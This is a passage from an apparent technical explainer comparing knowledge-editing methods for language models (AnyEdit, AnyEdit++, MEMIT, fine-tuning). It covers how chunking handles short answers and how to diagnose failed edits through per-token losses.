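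The same paper reports much higher BLEU scores for FT-UKE, a fine-tuning method, which reached 99.9 on Llama 3.1 and 99.5 on Qwen2.5 without the new cuts. If the only goal is to reproduce a long text, fine-tuning may be the better choice. But BLEU doesn't measure how much an edit damages other knowledge, so a fair comparison would also need tests of unrelated facts.

### When the answer is a short name

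A name of a few tokens does not need chunking. With its usual settings, AnyEdit treats any answer of up to 40 tokens as a single chunk, so it would still compute one vector and only put it in a different place. Even the two-word name in romanized Tamil, at about 12 tokens, is well below the length at which MEMIT's performance drops.

AnyEdit++ could make a short edit worse. It would create one chunk, starting at the most surprising of the first three tokens, which for "New Delhi" might be "Delhi". If the code follows the published description exactly, it would then leave "New" out of the optimization. This would do little harm if the old answer is "New York", but it could ruin the edit if the old answer begins with a different word.

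Some short answers still fail, as about one in ten did in Park and Jo's four-token tests on Llama 3. Measuring the per-token losses twice, first with the optimized vector inserted and then with the edited weights, makes the cause easier to find.

If the losses are high with the vector inserted, the likely causes are misplaced labels, too few optimization steps or too tight a limit on the delta. If they are low with the vector but high with the edited weights, the problem is in writing the vector into the weights, and a smaller batch, forward replay or a sparse penalty may help. Chunking would not fix misplaced labels and would give the weights an extra vector to reproduce, so for a short name it is worth trying only after these simpler changes.
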